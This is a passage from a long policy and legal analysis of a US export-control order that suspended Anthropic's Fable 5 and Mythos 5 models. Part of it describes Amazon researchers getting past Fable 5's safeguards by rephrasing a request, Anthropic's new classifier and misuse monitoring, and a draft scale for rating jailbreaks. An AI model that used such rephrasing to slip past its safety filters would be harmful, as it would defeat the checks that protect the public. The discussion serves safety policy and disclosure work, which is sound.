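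Moussouris treats her colleagues' willingness to sign without reading the paper as a measure of how strongly they felt. But because they hadn't read it, their hundred signatures add almost no support to her description of it. Their expertise counts for more on the general question of what rival models could already do, which many of them knew from daily work.

Zvi, who thinks the order was absurd, also states the strongest objection to the letter. He compares the finding to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the worrying part is that it got out. Amazon's researchers may have chosen easy problems, but they got past Fable 5's safeguards by rephrasing a request, and on that Friday afternoon nobody in government could be sure what else would get through. The comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't answer this objection, because GPT-5.5 had no model like Mythos behind its safeguards.

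Zvi argues that nothing escaped and that the model was working as intended, since programmers are supposed to ask Fable 5 to fix their code. Anthropic is more guarded. It says the technique worked only on requests that are probably harmless but that Fable 5's filters block as a precaution, and that further safeguards stood in the way of anything dangerous.

After the models returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fixing simple flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk. Exploit development is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. One demonstration against one simple flaw may barely count as exploit development, but it is closer to what Anthropic blocks than the company's phrase "routine defensive cybersecurity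 work" suggests.

The bear argument justifies urgent testing, and perhaps taking the model down during the tests. It is a much weaker reason to keep both models offline for more than two weeks. By then the government had access to the report, the models and Anthropic's engineers, and could have found out what the technique would reach.

### Amazon as investor, host and finder

Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and also runs Claude on its own machines for customers. Stamos says a host shares responsibility for the safety of the models it offers, and that, as he understands it, the US government's use of Claude runs on Amazon hardware. He thinks the research could have been the sort of testing Amazon would do on any model in its cloud.

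Other accounts differ. Zvi has an anonymous source who supports Politico's report that the government asked Amazon to look at Fable 5. He also quotes a Financial Times report that Jassy did not raise a problem specific to Anthropic. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes its warning more credible in one respect. mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, gives the administration some benefit of the doubt because the information came from a trusted company that was, if anything, biased in Anthropic's favour. But Amazon had other interests too, since as a host it could share the blame for an attack, and the government is an important customer. A financial stake also doesn't make a chief executive good at explaining the difference between a proof of concept and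 a full attack in a telephone call.

Publishing the report would settle several of these questions, including exactly which flaws the researchers used and what the exploit demonstration did. Secrecy made sense while the technique still worked. But Anthropic says it now blocks the technique almost every time, and the press has printed the essential prompt, so the case for withholding even an edited version is now fairly weak.

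### The safeguards before and after the order

Anthropic says that government testers, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one since. Amazon's discovery within days of launch does not contradict this, because it was apparently a narrow jailbreak.

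*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its classifiers refused some prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering. Some withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. This rule helps Anthropic investigate jailbreaks, but the rule and the strict classifiers together made it harder for outsiders to check the company's claims.

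During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded and attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), though repeated failures might draw attention to the account. The company's figure also covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

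Anthropic admits that the repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure for these false alarms. This partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defence. Her other claim, that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, looks too strong if the 99% figure is correct.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. According to the company's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found for Amazon, so the new classifier did little to keep this information from attackers. Its value lies in stopping a stronger model from answering a type of request that might lead to more serious harm. Officials are concerned about that risk, which Anthropic's tests did not address.

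Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Trade press articles such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeated the phrase, but relied on Anthropic's account. If Anthropic has represented CAISI fairly, the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. According to a US official, CAISI found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate in mid-June. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one unfixed vulnerability.

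On 12 June Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly on the ground that thorough monitoring would quickly catch successful attacks, but later evidence from the company suggests that its monitoring had gaps. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after replying. On Fable 5 it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, though they do not link this misuse to Amazon's technique.

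### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, developers and officials had no common measure of jailbreak severity like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has long given ordinary software flaws a numerical score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs a similar system, so that organisations know what to deal with first. By 18 June, Politico had reported that Anthropic and the government were discussing a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. Anthropic then began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned.

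The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

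The assessor adds up the scores to get a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may raise the level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

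Anthropic illustrates the shortcut with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero, even though the model's behaviour would be identical, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic has said much less about what a company must do at each level. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The draft sets no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks and no level at which a developer should withdraw a model. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI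 tests models for many leading developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the companies dispute the severity of findings, choose their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act at all. A shared scale could reduce disputes about severity, but this draft leaves the timetables to the companies.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The table scores Amazon's finding under the draft, first as Anthropic describes it and then as officials do. The scores are rough estimates based on public facts.

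| Criterion | Anthropic's description | Officials' description |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker public models gave the same results | At or near the maximum of 4: the bypass opened up Mythos's hacking abilities |
| Breadth | Low: a few simple flaws | High: potentially any code an attacker submits |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low to moderate: people had to do several steps by hand | Moderate to high: Mythos could do much of the remaining work |
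| Discoverability | High: the request was short and ordinary | High, for the same reason |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two sides agree on nearly everything that Amazon's researchers did, but their ratings fall at opposite ends of the scale. They disagree about whether capability gain should measure what the researchers obtained or what someone else might have obtained through the same opening. Anthropic's score of zero for capability gain also ends the scoring before the other criteria count, including discoverability, on which the finding does badly by any account. Zvi's experiment would supply the missing measurement. Without it, an assessor using this scale on 12 June would have had to guess the score that decided the result.

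If Moussouris is right that the behaviour cannot be fixed without harming the model, the draft counts that as a reason to raise the severity level, which is awkward for Moussouris's argument. Anthropic does not make clear whether an assessor could still raise the level after a zero for capability gain has stopped the scoring.

Anthropic, the company that the government had just shut down, was the draft's main author. Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is sensible, and many independent experts had done so for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic also made this argument in its own defence on the night of the order, and the draft turns it into a rule that would have classed Amazon's finding as merely informational. The rule also makes a jailbreak of one company's model less severe whenever a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, so carelessness across the industry would lower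 everyone's scores. However, the draft's ban on lowering a score stops a developer from downgrading a bad result after the fact.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed an alternative to the draft, a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria. More companies now support the approach, but they are still the companies whose models the government might want to shut down.

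## Whether export control law authorised the order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick needed a legal power to act on Amazon's finding, and he chose export control law, which covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the United States or are transferred to foreign people or companies. It isn't clear that Fable 5 did either. Its weights stayed on the host's servers while foreign customers sent in questions and received answers. No court is known to have ruled on whether such access is an export. Past Commerce Department guidance suggests that it usually isn't, though the government has some reasonable arguments that it is.

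### The Act, the regulations and the is-informed letter

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. It covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), by the law firm Akin Gump, explained that the Act gave the existing Export Administration Regulations a permanent legal basis. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations.

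The Export Administration Regulations apply to almost everything in the United States and to American-made items abroad, but exporters often need no licence. Whether they need one depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a control list of sensitive items. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item missing from the list is still subject to the regulations unless an exclusion applies. The bureau can also impose a licence requirement on an unlisted item by letter. The absence of AI models from any enforced list therefore did not by itself invalidate the June order. The Biden administration had added the weights of some models to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

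An is-informed letter takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the letters about chips concerned specific parties, mostly in China, whose work might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions often followed. The letter to Anthropic took the same form but covered every foreign person in the world.

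### What Lutnick's letter required

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to take either model out of the United States, move it from one foreign country to another, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person on American soil. Anthropic could apply through the bureau's ordinary online portal. The requirement would last until the bureau revised or rescinded it in another letter.

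The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* excludes permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses from the category "foreign person", so an Indian engineer with a green card could have kept using the models. Anthropic described the rule a little too broadly when it told the public that the order covered "any foreign national".

According to Harvard Law Review, the letter's operative terms were "sending or taking" the model abroad and "release of the model" to a foreigner. Anthropic could have argued that these terms, read literally, did not cover its ordinary service, because a customer who types a question into a hosted model neither receives the model nor has it released to them. The company does not seem to have made this argument publicly. Officials had made it clear by telephone that they wanted the models offline, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties.

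### The first ground: emerging technology

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, instructs the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, for example "by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore approved is-informed letters for this purpose and didn't limit them to particular countries.

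But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a procedure for identifying it. The president must run a continuing review with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The reviewers must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must also include a public comment period.

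Commerce has a poor record of identifying emerging and foundational technologies under section 4817. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* recounts a congressional commission's complaint that the department asked for comments in 2019 and 2020 and then did nothing further. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, may be right that is-informed letters in general don't need interagency review, but that doesn't show that anyone had put frontier AI models through the identification process required before the Secretary can use section 4817.

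Congress provided for interim controls on technology that officials have already identified, which suggests the controls are a stopgap until officials publish a full rule. The government could reasonably reply that interim controls would be useless if officials had to finish a long public procedure first, since a dangerous technology may appear overnight, but the text places identification before interim controls. Unless the government can point to an identification that covers these models, the first ground looks weak even if hosted access is an export.

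The section also requires the Secretary, when setting the level of control, to consider which countries face restrictions and who might use the technology and for what purpose. Lutnick required the same licence for a Canadian lawyer as for a Russian general. Nothing in his letter shows that he considered the difference, though he may have done so and decided that it didn't matter.

### The second ground: military intelligence

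The other provision is section 744.22(b), a regulation that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued under the Act in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). It allows the bureau to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* limits its targets to the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed states. These organisations include Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau.

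A worldwide order could make sense under this rule. The regulation covers the risk of diversion, and diverted goods usually pass through a third country. If Russian officers could use Mythos through a front company in Dubai, a licence requirement for Russia alone would not cover them. The rule also covers the targets "wherever located". The risk was plausible too. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt much else about the order, but they accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department's finding a factual basis.

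The order is hard to reconcile with the word "specific", because Lutnick required a licence for every export of the models to every foreign person. If the bureau may do that whenever an item might leak to the GRU, the regulation's list of countries hardly limits the bureau, because almost any useful technology might leak. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds regardless of country or end use.

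The regulation also requires officials to review licence applications with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a sale to Chinese military intelligence, but under Lutnick's order it would also have applied to a British hospital. The department restored access through exemptions in later letters, so it did not have to apply the presumption.

The two grounds fail for different reasons. Section 4817 has no list of target countries but requires an identified technology. Section 744.22 applies to any item but limits the department to particular foreign militaries. Lutnick needed to avoid both limits, and citing the provisions together doesn't remove either one. Both provisions also require an export.

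### Weights and outputs

Rozenshtein separates three things an export control on a model might cover: its weights, the content it produces, and access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest case because whoever has them has the model, so sending a copy abroad looks like any other transfer of sensitive technology. Giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco direct use of them is probably a deemed export, even though the weights stay in the country. However, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, deemed exports include technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine executes and people can't readily read. Weights resemble object code in that they are unreadable numbers that a machine uses. If a judge thought them closer to object code than to technology, a foreign employee could handle them in the United States without a licence. According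 to the Harvard essay, access to weights probably is a release of technology, and this seems the better view, since a person with the weights has everything needed to run the model.

A control on weights alone would have left Fable 5 online, because its customers never received the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, who Rozenshtein points out might include the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

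The government could make a wider argument based on the model's outputs. The Act defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Suppose Mythos gives a user in Minsk the steps for building a tool that requires an export licence. The reply is information that crosses a border, and it would clearly be an export if an American engineer had emailed the same text. It seems to make little difference that software wrote it.

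This argument supports controls on only some replies. Most of what people ask Fable 5 for is unrelated to controlled technology, and the regulations also exclude information that is already public. The department would have to say which items the outputs help to make, but Lutnick's letter named none and targeted the models themselves. To justify a ban on all foreign use because some outputs are dangerous, the government must also claim that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous replies from the rest. The two sides disagreed about that factual claim from the first day.

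### Is access an export?

For most customers, the order depended on the third possibility, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. The regulations list only a few ways to export something. An item can leave the country physically or electronically, or someone can release technology or source code to a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* defines a release as letting the person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or sharing the technology in speech or writing.

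A Fable 5 customer sees the model's replies, which can show how to fix a program or draft a contract but don't reveal the model's weights, design or code. The Harvard essay cites the bureau's explanation in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. On that view, the possibility that a customer might learn something about how the model works is not a release either.

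The bureau has also addressed cloud services directly, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. The first answered a company that rented out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the regulations did not cover this service, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It also told the company that it did not have to find out its customers' nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut down its models worldwide because it couldn't find out its customers' nationality.

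The 2009 case is an imperfect comparison with an AI model because customers ran their own programs on rented machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses a much closer case, in which people abroad used the provider's own application, with all its features, on a server in the United States and downloaded nothing. The bureau found no export of software. It saw no basis for requiring a licence even when the users worked for foreign governments and the application was a kind of encryption software that they could not freely have downloaded.

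The opinions are less binding on the department than a regulation. They depend on the facts each company described, and under the regulations nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the rules. The 2014 opinion also includes the statement that "there may be export of technology in this context", which helps the government by leaving room for the argument about outputs. But companies had relied on the opinions for years. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June, while the bureau was enforcing a letter that seems to contradict them.

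Anthropic might have hoped to avoid the regulations altogether through their exception for published software. The Harvard essay calls this plausible and describes the exception as covering software that has been "widely disseminated", but the regulations also require that the public can get the software "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could obtain a copy or share it. The exception fits a model whose weights anyone may download and share so, oddly, a developer that keeps its weights private is more exposed to export control than one that releases them.

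### The best case for the order

The government's lawyers could start with Congress's statement of policy in the U.S. Code, which calls for officials to identify critical technologies and control their release to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". A monthly subscription is a transaction, and if Congress was worried about foreigners acquiring dangerous capabilities, it shouldn't matter whether they download a file or log in to a server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that foreign users gain access to a capability while possession of the technology stays in the country.

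They could add that the definition of an export has expanded before. The regulations have long treated a conversation in an American laboratory as an export if it reveals controlled technology to a foreigner, though it isn't one in the ordinary sense. The Harvard essay observes that Congress appears to have accepted this by leaving the rule in place. The bureau also states in the regulations that they cover only the legal authority it has chosen to use, not all the authority it has. So the Act might permit controls on access even if the existing rules don't mention them.

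That argument supports writing a new rule but does little to justify the letter. Section 4817 directs the Secretary to set controls "under the Export Administration Regulations", and section 744.22 is one of those regulations. Both rely on the definition of an export that was in the rules in June. The department could have amended that definition quickly, because Congress has exempted its export rules from the usual public consultation. It would then have had to publish the change and apply it to every developer.

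The strongest argument may be a more technical one that neither Harvard nor Mayer Brown discusses. In December 2024 the bureau added a rule that an exporter who needs a licence to export a program also needs one to export its software key, the code that lets a customer use the program. The account credentials that Anthropic issues to a business look rather like software keys. If Lutnick could require a licence for exporting the model, then perhaps Anthropic also needed one before giving credentials to a foreign customer, whether or not any technology was "released".

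This argument has two difficulties. The rule on keys seems to be meant for a customer who already has the software and needs a key to unlock or renew it, because it refers to the "initial export" of the software together with its key. The rule also covers keys to software and hardware, whereas section 4817 covers only technology, so a government lawyer who called the model software to use the rule might undermine the first ground of the letter. Still, the rule's wording is close enough that a judge could accept the argument.

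The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, so it could hardly deny the danger in court. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the bureau doesn't treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export. A simpler objection is that distillation takes a huge volume of queries. It might therefore justify licences for very heavy users, but a developer in Toronto who asks for help with a few hundred lines of code isn't extracting the model.

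In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives an export lawyer's defence of the order and calls the government's case persuasive. According to this defence, officials who believe that a jailbreak has given foreigners serious hacking abilities should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a sensible way to use an emergency power and explains why Congress allowed is-informed letters, but the defence depends on there having been an export to stop.

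### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, which shows the bill going next to the Senate's banking committee. Baker McKenzie explains that the bill would amend the 2018 Act to let the department extend export controls to remote use of American goods, software or technology, where that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

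Explaining why the Remote Access Security Act was needed, Congressman Mike Lawler said in his office's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that under existing laws and regulations, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The Senate sponsors were more cautious, saying in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" the matter.

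Lawyers disagree about how much a bill like this proves. Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt, and what members thought in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The Senate sponsors' wording is also consistent with a gap that the department might fill by interpretation. But the bill shows that the department's reading was not the common understanding in Washington. Its backers were thinking mostly of Chinese companies renting American chips, and they thought they needed a new law even for that, although it is a stronger case for control than a chatbot subscription.

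### Other powers the government might have used

Export law itself offers some alternatives. In its 2009 opinion, the bureau warned that a cloud provider could need a licence even for a service outside the regulations, if it knew that the service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. This restriction applies to what Americans do, so it doesn't require an export. The bureau extended it to some military-intelligence uses in 2021. It suits hosted models better than anything Lutnick cited, but under the 2009 opinion the provider must know about the forbidden use. The restriction would have stopped Anthropic from serving a customer it recognised as the GRU, but would have affected almost no other customers.

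Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead place models above some technical threshold in 0Y521, a temporary category of its control list. Every developer would then know what level of capability concerned the government. But this would still control items, so the question about access would remain.

Arms export law is another possible authority for the order if officials thought of Mythos as a cyberweapon, as David Sacks's public comments suggested. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists the Arms Export Control Act as a separate authority over defence articles, and the 2018 Act leaves the president and the State Department free to designate more of them. Nobody in the government has publicly proposed treating a general-purpose AI model, used mostly for office work, as a munition.

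Emergency economic powers go further in one respect, because they cover services. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury uses it for sanctions. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* noted that an American company that lets someone in Iran use its software remotely may not be exporting the software under the bureau's cloud opinions, but it is certainly exporting a service. The Treasury already bars some cloud services to Russia.

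IEEPA has a large exemption, however, because the Berman Amendment bars the president from using it to restrict trade in "informational materials". Fable 5 and its replies might qualify, since they consist largely of text. The case is less clear for replies written on demand, because the Treasury's exemption is for materials that already exist, and working exploit code is a poor example of the free exchange of ideas that the amendment is meant to protect.

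The Harvard essay treats this exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. That seems wrong for one of Lutnick's two grounds. Section 4817 forbids the Secretary to use it to control any technology described in section 1702(b), the part of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. A challenger could therefore raise the exemption against the June order even if IEEPA was not at issue in the case. The military-intelligence regulation, Lutnick's other ground, has no such clause of its own, so the department would presumably rely on it instead.

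Executive Order 13873, on the supply chain for information technology, is a poor legal basis for the shutdown order. The president issued the executive order to keep equipment and services controlled by foreign adversaries out of American networks, but Anthropic is an American company supplying its models abroad. Under it, officials also determine which countries or persons are adversaries, and they could not find that all foreigners are.

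The Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic in February, mainly lets the president make companies supply things. The president can require a firm to put defence orders first and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. A lawyer might say the June order allocated a service by reserving access for approved users. That would strain a law meant for shortages. Anthropic could serve foreigners and the Pentagon at the same time, so keeping foreigners out would not free up anything the military lacked.

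None of these powers clearly authorises what Lutnick did. The closest is the power to sanction named foreign parties, but such sanctions would have let Anthropic keep serving everyone else.

### Whether a court could review it

Congress has made export controls unusually hard to challenge, so an unlawful order can survive. People who sue a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts functions under the 2018 Act from both the consultation requirement and this judicial review, with narrow exceptions.

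The National Academies record that the export statute of 1979 was the only major one to exempt the Commerce Department from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. When that statute lapsed, the department continued its controls under IEEPA and lost the exemption. The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, observed that the Administrative Procedure Act allowed judicial review because IEEPA does not mention it, and the department did not dispute this. Congress restored the exemption in 2018. When Lutnick relied on export law in June, he chose the power least open to judicial review, whether or not that was his reason.

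A company can still bring constitutional claims, for example that the order restricts speech or denied the company a fair procedure. Courts have also long heard claims that an official acted entirely outside the law. The exemption covers only functions exercised "under" the 2018 Act, so a challenger can also argue that it doesn't cover a control on something that isn't an export.

But judges set a high bar for claims of this sort. They generally want a plain violation of a clear limit, and a debatable reading of the word "release" might not be enough, so the department could win the case even if it lost the argument about what an export is. The lack of an identified technology under section 4817 may be a better point for a challenger, because the statute sets out identification as a definite step and a court can check whether officials took it. Even then, the government could rely on the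 military-intelligence ground. Judges also tend to defer on national security, as the D.C. Circuit's majority did in September when it upheld one of the Pentagon's labels against Anthropic.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic never challenged the June order in court, but one of its customers did, on 23 June, in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the plaintiff as a San Jose company whose drafting and case-management tools for lawyers are built on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but its software developers include Canadians working from Canada.

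Legion's Canadian staff matter to the case because Legion could say that the order applied to its own team. An American company with only American staff would have had to admit that the order didn't cover it. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company can't recover the competitive position it loses during a suspension.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and alleged that the government had exceeded the 2018 Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. Like the Harvard essay, it argued that using a hosted model is not a release, and it also invoked the exemption for informational materials. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement. The claim under the Administrative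 Procedure Act has to overcome the 2018 Act's exemption from that statute. The claim that Lutnick exceeded the 2018 Act avoids this obstacle if Legion can frame it as a challenge to an official acting outside his powers.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued. No ruling on Legion's claims appears to have been reported, and it is unclear whether the case is still open. The government could make the obvious argument that the case should be dismissed because there is no longer an order for a judge to set aside. Legion could answer that a defendant shouldn't be able to escape judgment by stopping the conduct after being sued, particularly as Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. The success of that argument would depend on how likely the judge thinks a second order is.

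### What a withdrawn order leaves behind

The June order sets no legal precedent, because no judge has endorsed the department's theory. Anthropic's compliance is not a concession that the theory is right, since a company that could be prosecuted for disobeying an order has good reason to obey it even if it believes the order is unlawful.

The department hasn't abandoned the theory either. When it eased the order on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence would no longer be required to export the Mythos model to approved organisations, which still treated their use of it as an export. His final letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also said a licence was "no longer required", but he did not say that the department had lacked the power to require one.

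While the models were still offline, members of Congress wrote in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Congressman Liccardo's office, 2026) that the order appeared to be "a significant new application" of export control powers. Mayer Brown warns that if remote use of a model is an export, the same reasoning could cover any AI product sold over the cloud, especially security tools that find software flaws. It could also cover foreign engineers who maintain the systems. The firm also offers a narrower reading, that the department was concerned only with these models' offensive abilities. The letter's text doesn't settle which reading is right, so a company planning a product has to guess.

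In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward under the White House's voluntary process for sharing models before release. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. So officials already use the order to give developers a reason to cooperate, which they can do without a court having approved it. As more companies cooperate to avoid such a letter, a judge becomes less likely ever to rule on whether the department may send one.

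## Data-protection suspensions: ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Three years before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, forced ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks. The Garante had a firmer legal basis than Lutnick, because European privacy law expressly allows a regulator to ban the processing of personal data. It also gave its reasons publicly, but they concerned people's data. ChatGPT returned with new notices and forms, and nobody had asked OpenAI to change the model.

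### The order of 30 March 2023

The Garante's inquiry was prompted by a data breach on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision fining OpenAI, the company confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards.

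According to Liguori and Foco, the Garante based the order itself on other problems. OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT also gave out inaccurate information about people. OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but OpenAI did not check users' ages, so younger children could get answers unsuitable for them.

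Journalists had reported the bug, but the Garante made these four findings itself. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under an internal rule for urgent cases, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April. The urgency is hard to explain, because the findings described how OpenAI had run ChatGPT since its launch the previous November. In a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quoted in reply, the lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the order gave no reason why the matter could not wait for the full panel. The risk to children is probably the best justification, though it had also existed for four months.

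The Garante did not need a judge's permission and acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a privacy regulator impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. A company that disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

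Read literally, the order also protected Italians who had never used ChatGPT but whose details were in its training data. OpenAI's block on Italian connections did not protect them, since a user in France could still ask ChatGPT about a mayor in Sicily. The Garante does not seem to have pursued this issue, though it later set several conditions to benefit non-users.

### The conditions and the return

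OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and two days later its executives spoke to the Garante's members by video. The company then asked them to lift the ban. In the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), they set nine conditions. OpenAI had to:

1. publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it processed their data to train its models;
2. give people in Italy a way to object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties;
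3. give them a way to have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible;
4. show users the notice before they registered, or when they first returned;
5. stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely instead on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest";
6. let users object to such training, if it chose legitimate interest;
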